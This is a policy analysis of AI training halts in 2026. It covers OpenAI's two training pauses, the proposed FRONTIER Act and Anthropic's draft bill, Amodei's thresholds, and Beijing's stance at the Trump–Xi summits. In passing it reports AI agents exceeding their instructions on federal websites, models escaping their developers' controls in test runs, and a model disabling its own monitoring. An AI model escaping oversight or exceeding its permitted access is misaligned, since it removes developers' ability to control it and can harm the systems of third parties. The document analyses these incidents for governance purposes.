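OpenAI gave no exact dates for the first pause, but on August 18 it described the two-week pause in the past tense, which implies that the pause had begun by August 4. ABC News reported on August 18 that the company would pause, although the pause had apparently already ended. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, described the pause as a response to the finding about Astra, but OpenAI reached that finding only on the night of August 6. The Hugging Face attack is the more likely cause, though early test results for Astra may have contributed.

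*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the first pause in July, probably referring to the restrictions OpenAI imposed straight after the attack. It also reports that the company decided on the second pause hours after disclosing, on September 25, that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. But OpenAI says training had stopped five days earlier. Anyone relying on the public announcements would have thought the second pause lasted four weeks.

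The late announcements would be a serious problem for a reciprocal halt. Foreign developers had no chance to match the first pause, because OpenAI announced it only when it was over. They had six days to match the second.

### Whether rivals slowed down

Neither pause clearly led another developer to pause. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. 北京商报 reported that by late September Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. The newspaper presented these steps as a response to Anthropic's own accidents, three escapes found in a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. This account comes from a single report, and pausing "non-essential" training could leave the most important runs untouched.

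The article mentioned no Chinese developer slowing down. Chinese companies had little reason to, since OpenAI had asked nothing of them and its failures concerned its own research environment. Two weeks is also too short to visibly change release schedules that run over several months.

The United States probably lost almost none of its lead. Even if OpenAI had been the clear leader and had stopped all its training both times, it would have lost 25 days, about a seventh of a six-month lead. The national loss would have been smaller because Anthropic and Google kept working. Abandoning one run and delaying its largest may have set OpenAI back further, but OpenAI was only one of several American companies at the frontier.

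### How Washington reacted

The federal government appears to have treated the pauses as OpenAI's own business. Condon reported no official objection to the second pause, although President Trump had just said the country would not be "putting on brakes". The Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose data or websites the incidents involved, commented on whether anyone had reached private information or damaged their systems. On September 29, while training was still stopped, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due to attend a White House meeting of AI executives with Trump. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

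OpenAI planned to have government agencies help test Astra, but it did not need official permission to stop or restart training. Pressure in Congress was for more restraint. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, described growing efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

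The lack of objection is weak evidence that Washington would accept a treaty halt. OpenAI's released models remained available, its American competitors kept training, and the company could resume whenever it chose. The government also had no obvious legal way to make a private company train a model, so an official who disliked the pause could do little except complain.

### Why companies want their rivals to stop too

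OpenAI paused alone but wanted the whole field to coordinate. In August its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Siddiqui reported that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. In *The AI policy window is open*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), promised that the company would slow or stop work it could not make safe enough, and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

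In the earlier example, a developer that stopped alone gave up six months of progress to delay a dangerous ability by two months. Coordinating with other developers would solve this but carries legal risks. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 revision dropped the general promise to pause alone. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it had a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

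That condition fits badly with a long developer-specific halt. If Anthropic were two months ahead of its closest rival, its reason to wait would disappear once that rival caught up, but a treaty might still require it to stay stopped for another four months. Anthropic's public appeals have been consistent with the policy. In June 2026 it published a warning about self-improving models and called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A global pause would also bind the rivals whose progress makes stopping alone unattractive.

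The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower condition, which lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The clause covers the strength of safeguards and gives no rule for ending a training pause when a competitor catches up. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

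These conditions are reasonable for long halts, but they also give every company an excuse not to pause, because each can point to the others and judge for itself how far ahead it is. OpenAI's conduct shows that a short pause doesn't need to wait for rivals. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that powerful AI would be needed for defence but wrote that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

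### Differences from a halt imposed from abroad

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop important training runs, keep serving customers and start again within weeks. They also show why other countries might not trust a company to decide when to restart. OpenAI announced its improved safeguards on August 18, and another model escaped 33 days later. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Under a treaty, foreign governments would probably want independent tests before a restart, which could lengthen the halt and take the decision out of American control.

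OpenAI also chose which work to stop. It could continue smaller training runs, prioritize safety research and release Astra between the pauses. A treaty would need a stricter definition of a halt. Otherwise, a company could comply formally while moving its staff and chips to work the rule did not cover. The stricter the definition, the greater the losses from a halt, and the weaker the government's calm response to OpenAI's pauses would be as evidence that it would accept one.

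No pause in 2026 lasted long enough for Chinese developers to catch up, or continued after OpenAI wanted to end it. Either kind of pause would be a much better test of the US government's tolerance.

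## US bills that would let the government stop an American developer

The US government could halt its own developers without a treaty. If Congress let a federal official block dangerous training runs, that official could stop companies under US jurisdiction while Chinese developers continued training. Several proposals for such a power circulated in 2026, but none had become law by early December. They are better evidence than the president's remarks to reporters of what American politicians might accept, because they specify who could stop whom and on what grounds.

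### Voluntary steps by the White House

In May 2026, President Trump postponed an executive order on AI over concerns about competition with China. His advisers disagreed about what it should do, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. David Sacks favoured little or no regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted companies to show the government new models voluntarily. Hegseth's position seems at odds with his January memorandum, which treated moving too slowly as the greater danger, though he may have wanted tighter control over who could use the strongest models without slowing their development.

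The order that Trump signed on June 2 came closest to Wiles's position. It set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model's release. A developer that agrees to a review delays its sales by a month at most and can keep training throughout. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the order's predecessors, most of which removed or prevented regulation. The administration kept the review framework confidential, and in September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

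The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on September 29. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The Accord goes further than the June order, but the companies still decide whether to stop training.

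### Three proposals for stopping a model

The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more members of each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Amodei then outlined a third approach in his November essay.

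| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could be stopped | Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government or licensed outside testers |
| Evidence | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Proof in court of a foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk | Test results, or abilities that have outrun safety measures |
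| How long | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No fixed term reported | Until safety catches up; separately, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| Does foreign conduct matter? | Not a condition | No condition reported | Not a condition, but Amodei wants tighter export controls as well |

No known version of these proposals makes a halt depend on whether China also stops, so legislators from both parties have sponsored a power to halt one American company's training while its foreign rivals continue. But they have not endorsed a long halt or given up American control over when it ends.

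### How an order under the FRONTIER Act would work

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving weapons help that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count, so the Pentagon's lawful use of a model would not be grounds for an order.

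A model that could break into well-defended networks would cross a capability trigger for hacking, whatever precautions its developer took. Under the bill, the Secretary would instead judge the danger that remained after those precautions, and would not have to act on that judgment.

Licensed outside evaluators would supply some of the evidence. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to retain one. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary. The Secretary would not have to act on the referral.

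In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full written finding, and without advance notice if there was no time for it. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the government would have to justify the order there. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

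A six-month halt would therefore require a provisional order, a final order and at least one renewal, so the Commerce Department would have to make its case three times. Nothing limits the number of renewals. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and a lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order.

Under the bill, an order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could face up to ten years in prison. Unlike in OpenAI's pauses, the Secretary would choose which work to stop and when it could resume, but would have to lift an order once the developer met the conditions stated in it or the risk had passed.

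Each order would be a developer-specific halt, naming one developer and one or more of its models. In the earlier example, stopping only Developer A shortened the US lead by just two months. But if the Secretary also stopped Developer B when it reached A's level, the lead would fall from eight months to two. Successive orders under the bill could thus add up to something close to a national halt. A Secretary worried about China could avoid this by not stopping B, but B would then develop the same dangerous ability.

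The bill doesn't list a rival's progress among the grounds for lifting an order, so it has no snapback clause. The Secretary could achieve much the same result by not renewing the order. The bill's definition of a developer doesn't mention nationality, and might cover a Chinese company that does business in the United States. An American court could penalise that company's American operations but could hardly stop a training run in Beijing.

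### Anthropic's draft and the role of a judge

Anthropic's draft uses similar thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but makes a model much harder to stop. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

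Under that instruction, the developer's lawyers could argue that an order would harm the public by letting a Chinese company catch up, and the judge would have to weigh that argument. The FRONTIER Act does not require such weighing before an emergency order.

It is also unclear whether the judge could stop training. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's account of Politico's report, says the government could block a model's release or use. The draft mentions development where it forbids any other federal department, agency or officer to suspend a model. A company could therefore keep training a model that it was not allowed to release.

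Anthropic had reason to fear unchecked federal power. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the administration decided that summer to restrict two of Anthropic's models in a "whirlwind series of phone calls" with the company's executives. The FRONTIER Act would address this problem by making its procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use export law for that purpose, so the bill would both expand and limit the president's power.

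Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft and that the company promised changes. Hashim noted that the draft was stronger than the House bill in some respects, including its rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research. The company said the draft reflected a framework it had published in June. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that lawmakers might eventually need a threshold based on what models can do, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

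### Amodei's thresholds and waiting period

Amodei's November outline includes capability triggers, unlike the plan in his September essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, listed the outline's five principles. They include thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept pace with their abilities. Government or licensed testers could also block training inside a company, well before any planned release. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.

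Yet Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. That position is compatible with his thresholds if they stop one model at a time and its developer can soon fix the problem. But if every leading American developer reached a threshold and none could meet the safety requirement, his outline would produce a national halt, which he said in December the United States should accept only if China joined.

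The waiting period is milder because it would let a developer keep training. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, however, the developer could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors and each generation speeds up work on the next.

The research group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). A rough estimate of the progress a developer might lose during the wait could therefore assume that it works at half its normal speed without any AI help.

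| Waiting period | Most progress lost per new model |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 45 days |

The actual loss should be smaller, since researchers could still use the previous model. But the wait would apply to each new model that was much stronger than the last. A company that trained two such models a year could lose up to three months of progress annually under a 90-day wait, or half of a six-month lead over China. If future models sped up research more than current ones do, the company would lose more progress during each wait, and the wait would also do more to prevent a runaway acceleration.

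Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic adopted 14 days, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 days in law, a gap one would expect if a company fears losing ground to rivals that don't wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was less charitable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argued that the driver needed to stop rather than slow down slightly.

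### Objections in Congress and the White House

Axios reported in December that Sacks called the November outline regulatory capture, repeating the charge he had made in September. The charge fits the FRONTIER Act poorly, because a start-up would not have to retain a licensed evaluator until it had billions of dollars in revenue.

Anthropic's draft is more vulnerable to a different kind of capture. Developers could pay their own evaluators, who would need no licence. Hashim quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". Bullock worries that established companies would escape regulation, and stricter licensing would help prevent that.

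The objection about China is harder to answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarised Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei accordingly supports three bills to tighten export controls. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If that is about right, the lead could survive an emergency order against one developer or a wait of a few months, but not a national halt longer than the lead itself, unless export controls slow China a great deal.

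Members of Congress have also disagreed about who should hold the power. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the federal government to have a larger role in reviewing models than Senate negotiators were proposing. Democrats have resisted federal preemption, which means overriding state laws, because they fear it would weaken the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York.

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. In November, Amodei took a different position from his company's draft, writing that states should be free to go beyond federal law in most areas.

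### Prospects after the midterms

In the old Congress, eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). A separate "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

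Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on a bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. Semafor considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, so it might not cover a model that escapes its developer's control.

Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses by wide margins in the November midterms and will control the committees and the timetable in the new Congress. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Hearings could force companies to disclose more about their models, even if no bill passes.

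A new law would still usually need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Supporters would need many Republicans. They might avoid having to pass the measure on its own by attaching it to a bill that Trump wants, such as the annual defence bill.

Trump is more likely to sign a law that gives his Commerce Secretary a choice than one that stops training automatically. He has already restricted an American developer when he could decide the timing, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve most of that freedom. Its ban on using other legal powers for the same purpose might deter him. Amodei's thresholds would be harder to accept, because they could force a halt when he thought China was too close behind.

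The American public would probably support some restraint. Between April 25 and May 5, 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Their question, which did not mention China, asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

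In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, according to Time. Another 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. But the more popular option would restrain every country, so the result is evidence of support for a mutual halt. Neither poll included a question about whether Washington should stop an American company while Chinese developers kept training, and both predate the incidents of 2026.

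## Beijing's position and the September 2026 summit

By early December 2026, the Chinese government had neither accepted nor rejected a training halt. Its officials had objected to an American plan that would both slow AI and hold China back. They also claim that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and much of Beijing's likely attitude to a halt follows from that claim.

### What Chinese officials and scientists have said

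China's Foreign Ministry responded to the American slowdown call on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay appeared. Xinhua's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026) reports the whole exchange. Asked about the call and about Amodei's warning of a Chinese lead, spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that AI concerned the welfare of all humanity and that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt its global governance. Guo rejected Amodei's description of China but gave no view on whether anyone should slow down.

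The next day Guo said that AI governance needed "true multilateralism" (邵 and 吴, 2026, *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义*). On September 28 he stressed the central role of the United Nations and said China was ready to keep talking with the United States (Xinhua, 2026, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*). China would therefore probably want other countries to help write any rule on halts, which might make the rule look fairer but would also make it take longer to negotiate.

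The claim to an equal right comes from China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Under it, all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. The initiative also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, terms Beijing uses for American chip controls. A halt that left those controls in place would conflict with China's stated principles even if it bound every developer equally.

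China's security establishment has been more open about the dangers. Castillo and Chan reported that, in an article published around the time of the slowdown call, the head of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, urged China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the system might cover espionage and leaks as well as models that escape control. The article is evidence of concern, but not of support for stopping any training.

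Xi Jinping said at the September summit in Washington that AI must remain "under human control" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*), a principle already included in the 2023 initiative. A model that switches off its own monitoring has left human control, but one that breaks into a foreign network on an officer's orders has not. Beijing might therefore accept a halt triggered by disobedient behaviour more readily than one triggered by hacking ability.

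Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed a statement with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that set out red lines for AI in every country. The red lines included AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval and carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own. These are close to capability triggers, but the signatories could not commit Beijing to them.

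### How different halts look from Beijing

A worldwide halt would preserve the American lead, so Chinese officials could reasonably see it as an agreement to keep China in second place, even if its purpose were safety. A halt that stopped only the leader would narrow the gap.

The difference grows with the length of the halt. Suppose governments agree to stop training until researchers solve a safety problem, which takes five years. If everyone freezes on the day the American leader reaches the trigger, Chinese developers spend those five years in second place. If the trigger is instead a ceiling that everyone may train up to, Chinese developers draw level about six months after the Americans reach it. No model passes the trigger under either rule, but the ceiling lets more developers reach it, which creates more chances for theft or accidents. Beijing would have good reason to insist on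 the ceiling, and Washington on the freeze.

A freeze would be somewhat less bad for China than this suggests, because a halt to training would not stop it from building chip factories. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, 2026) reports that Chinese-made AI accelerators, the chips that run and train models, took more than 41% of their home market in 2025. China might resume training with a much stronger domestic chip supply. But American companies would also keep building data centres, and the hardware gap could widen during a freeze, since the same article puts private AI investment in the United States at about 23 times China's.

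A leader-only halt would also protect China from the leader's model. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published after the May summit, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Chinese officials at first suspected Anthropic's Mythos was hype, or a pretext for denying China access. Later they worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. On that view, each month that an American developer stops training would give Chinese engineers more time to repair their systems.

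Beijing did not welcome the American slowdown in September, although it would have helped China catch up. The most likely reason is that Amodei had paired the slowdown with tighter controls on chips. A government that expects to lose access to chips in return for a temporary American slowdown may well prefer the existing race.

Chinese suspicion also extends to who would write the rules. The Fudan University researchers noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, had said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He also wanted to put American practices and values into AI models and spread them worldwide. The researchers saw this as an ambition to compete over norms. Even a technically sound hacking test would probably meet the same suspicion if it were designed in Washington.

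The dispute over Nvidia's H200 chip suggests how China would react to inspection. American regulations issued in January 2026 allowed sales of the chip if the US government received a share of the revenue and the chips passed through the United States for testing. The Fudan researchers wrote that these conditions increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access, and that accepting such terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. A halt that ended only when American evaluators approved a Chinese model would require China to recognise much more American authority. China might accept joint evaluators, or tests that each government runs on its own companies.

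### If a Chinese developer crossed the trigger first

A Chinese company could reach a trigger first even while the United States leads overall. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had weak cyber results, so a Chinese company is unlikely to reach a hacking trigger first for now, but the model's win in front-end coding shows that the overall leader doesn't always lead in every ability.

Beijing could stop such a company faster than Washington could. In November 2020, Chinese regulators blocked a share sale of about $37 billion by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The following year they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. Neither company could count on an independent court to overrule the regulators. Officials have further influence over managers through party committees inside large private companies and small state shareholdings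 in some technology businesses.

Ant's case shows that the Party will accept heavy losses at a national champion, but that order didn't give any foreign company a chance to overtake China. A training halt would hurt China more if American rivals kept training. There is no public example of Beijing halting a frontier training run because a model had become too dangerous.

Officials would also disagree about where the danger lay. Lee divides them into security hawks and development boosters. The hawks distrust American chips and want China to depend on its own, so they might see a Chinese model that outperformed American ones as a success worth protecting. But they would also fear a model that could attack Chinese networks without orders. Lee expects Beijing to tighten rules on AI agents while speeding up their development, because it sees agents as a chance to leap ahead of the United States.

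If Moonshot crossed a hacking trigger while DeepSeek and Alibaba were two months behind, the easiest response would be to stop Moonshot and let the other two continue, since China would give up only that two-month lead. China's chip shortage makes this option more attractive than it would be in the United States, because officials could press Moonshot to lend its idle computing power to the other two. But the extra computing power would help them build a second dangerous model sooner. If Beijing stopped all three, American companies with far more chips could quickly pass them, and export controls might then prevent China from regaining the lead.

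Military demand would give China another reason to keep training. Its armed forces want AI for intelligence analysis, drones and cyber operations, and its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. If Moonshot's model were the best hacking tool in the world, the state might order the company to stop and then continue the work in a military laboratory, which would comply with a rule written only for companies. Preventing this would require a rule that also covered state projects in China and the United States, which the Pentagon would probably dislike as much as the People's Liberation Army would.

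Chinese companies' practice of releasing open-weight models creates another difficulty. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published models that anyone can download, run and train further. Castillo and Chan noted that Xi has presented China as a pioneer of an open-source AI community. If Moonshot had already published the model that crossed the trigger, a halt would stop Moonshot, but a company in California or Singapore could continue training from the same weights, and no government could recall every copy.

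Timing therefore matters more for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. A trigger test during training, before publication, could still allow the model to be contained. Beijing would also have to forbid the release, and would lose some diplomatic and commercial benefits by doing so. The Fudan researchers observed that cheap Chinese open models lead developers around the world to build on Chinese software and cloud services. They also argued that many AI risks become visible only after large-scale use. If they are right, a test during training will miss some dangers, which will emerge too late to contain an open-weight model.

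Beijing would probably stop a single company, quickly and perhaps secretly, if its model threatened Chinese networks or the Party's control. It would be much less likely to stop all its leading developers while American ones kept training, or to let foreigners decide when Chinese developers could resume. Washington's record suggests that it also prefers brief restrictions that it controls.

### The three summits of 2026

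Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI each time, but neither government announced any limit on training.

| Meeting | Reported result on AI | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | The governments would resume official talks on AI | Format and agenda |
| Washington, late September | A dialogue due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and in what detail |
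| Shenzhen, November 19 | Humans would take part in major military decisions, and "minimum guardrails" would be good | What "minimum" means |

Official US-China talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and lapsed after Trump returned to office in 2025. They had restarted by the time Xi reached Washington. China's Commerce Ministry said on September 24 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

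In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The summit's outcome roughly matched that assessment. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported, citing a White House fact sheet, that the governments would create a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (quoted by Mills). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

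The two governments described their agreement on vocabulary differently. The White House said both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), and two days later Guo was still saying "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless in a press release, but if the two sides of a halt agreement understood "frontier model" or "training" differently, one could continue work that the other believed had stopped.

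The incident channel is a modest but useful step towards a halt. Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* that Bessent hoped the November talks would produce a shared understanding of major risks such as runaway AI agents. With a working channel, Washington could have told Beijing on September 20 that OpenAI had stopped training after an escape, five days before OpenAI's public announcement. But neither government has promised to report such events, and news that a leading developer has stopped could also encourage a rival to speed up.

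Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, wrote that the leaders had wasted an opportunity and that Washington, Beijing and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded that neither government intended to slow down. The results support García Herrero's judgement about September, although a government that would never slow down alone might still do so in return for something.

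### Whether the November dialogue met

On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

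Trump and Xi then discussed AI themselves on November 19. Accounts of the summit don't mention a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as one. The two governments published no agreed test, threshold or reporting rule by the end of November.

After returning home, Bessent described the main result: the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in decisions on major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has to train fewer models to keep the new promise, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. He added that American developers had to keep their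 lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to suppress AI. Three days earlier his administration had announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the meeting. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

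So far the two governments have agreed only to measures that leave their relative positions unchanged. A one-sided halt would be much harder to agree on because it would immediately change those positions.

### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think pressure could overcome this obstacle. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal.

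The premise that Beijing would reject a permanent second place fits its claim to an equal right to develop and its resistance to conditions on American chips. The premise is strongest for a deal with no end date, because a six-month halt would not make China permanently second. Beijing might accept a halt of that length if it feared the next generation of models. A security benefit can persuade Beijing to accept an unequal position, at least on paper. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after far fewer tests than the United States, although it has not ratified it.

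The threat would work by making China's alternative to a deal worse. A freeze that keeps China six months behind has little appeal if Chinese leaders expect to catch up within two years. It is more attractive if they expect throttling to push them 12 months behind, because the freeze would then keep the gap six months smaller. For the threat to work, Washington must be able to slow China, and Chinese leaders must believe that Washington will hold back if they agree to the freeze.

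Chip controls seem able to slow Chinese developers, as Moonshot's forecast of slower releases suggests. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chipmaking, which would give Washington time to use this leverage.

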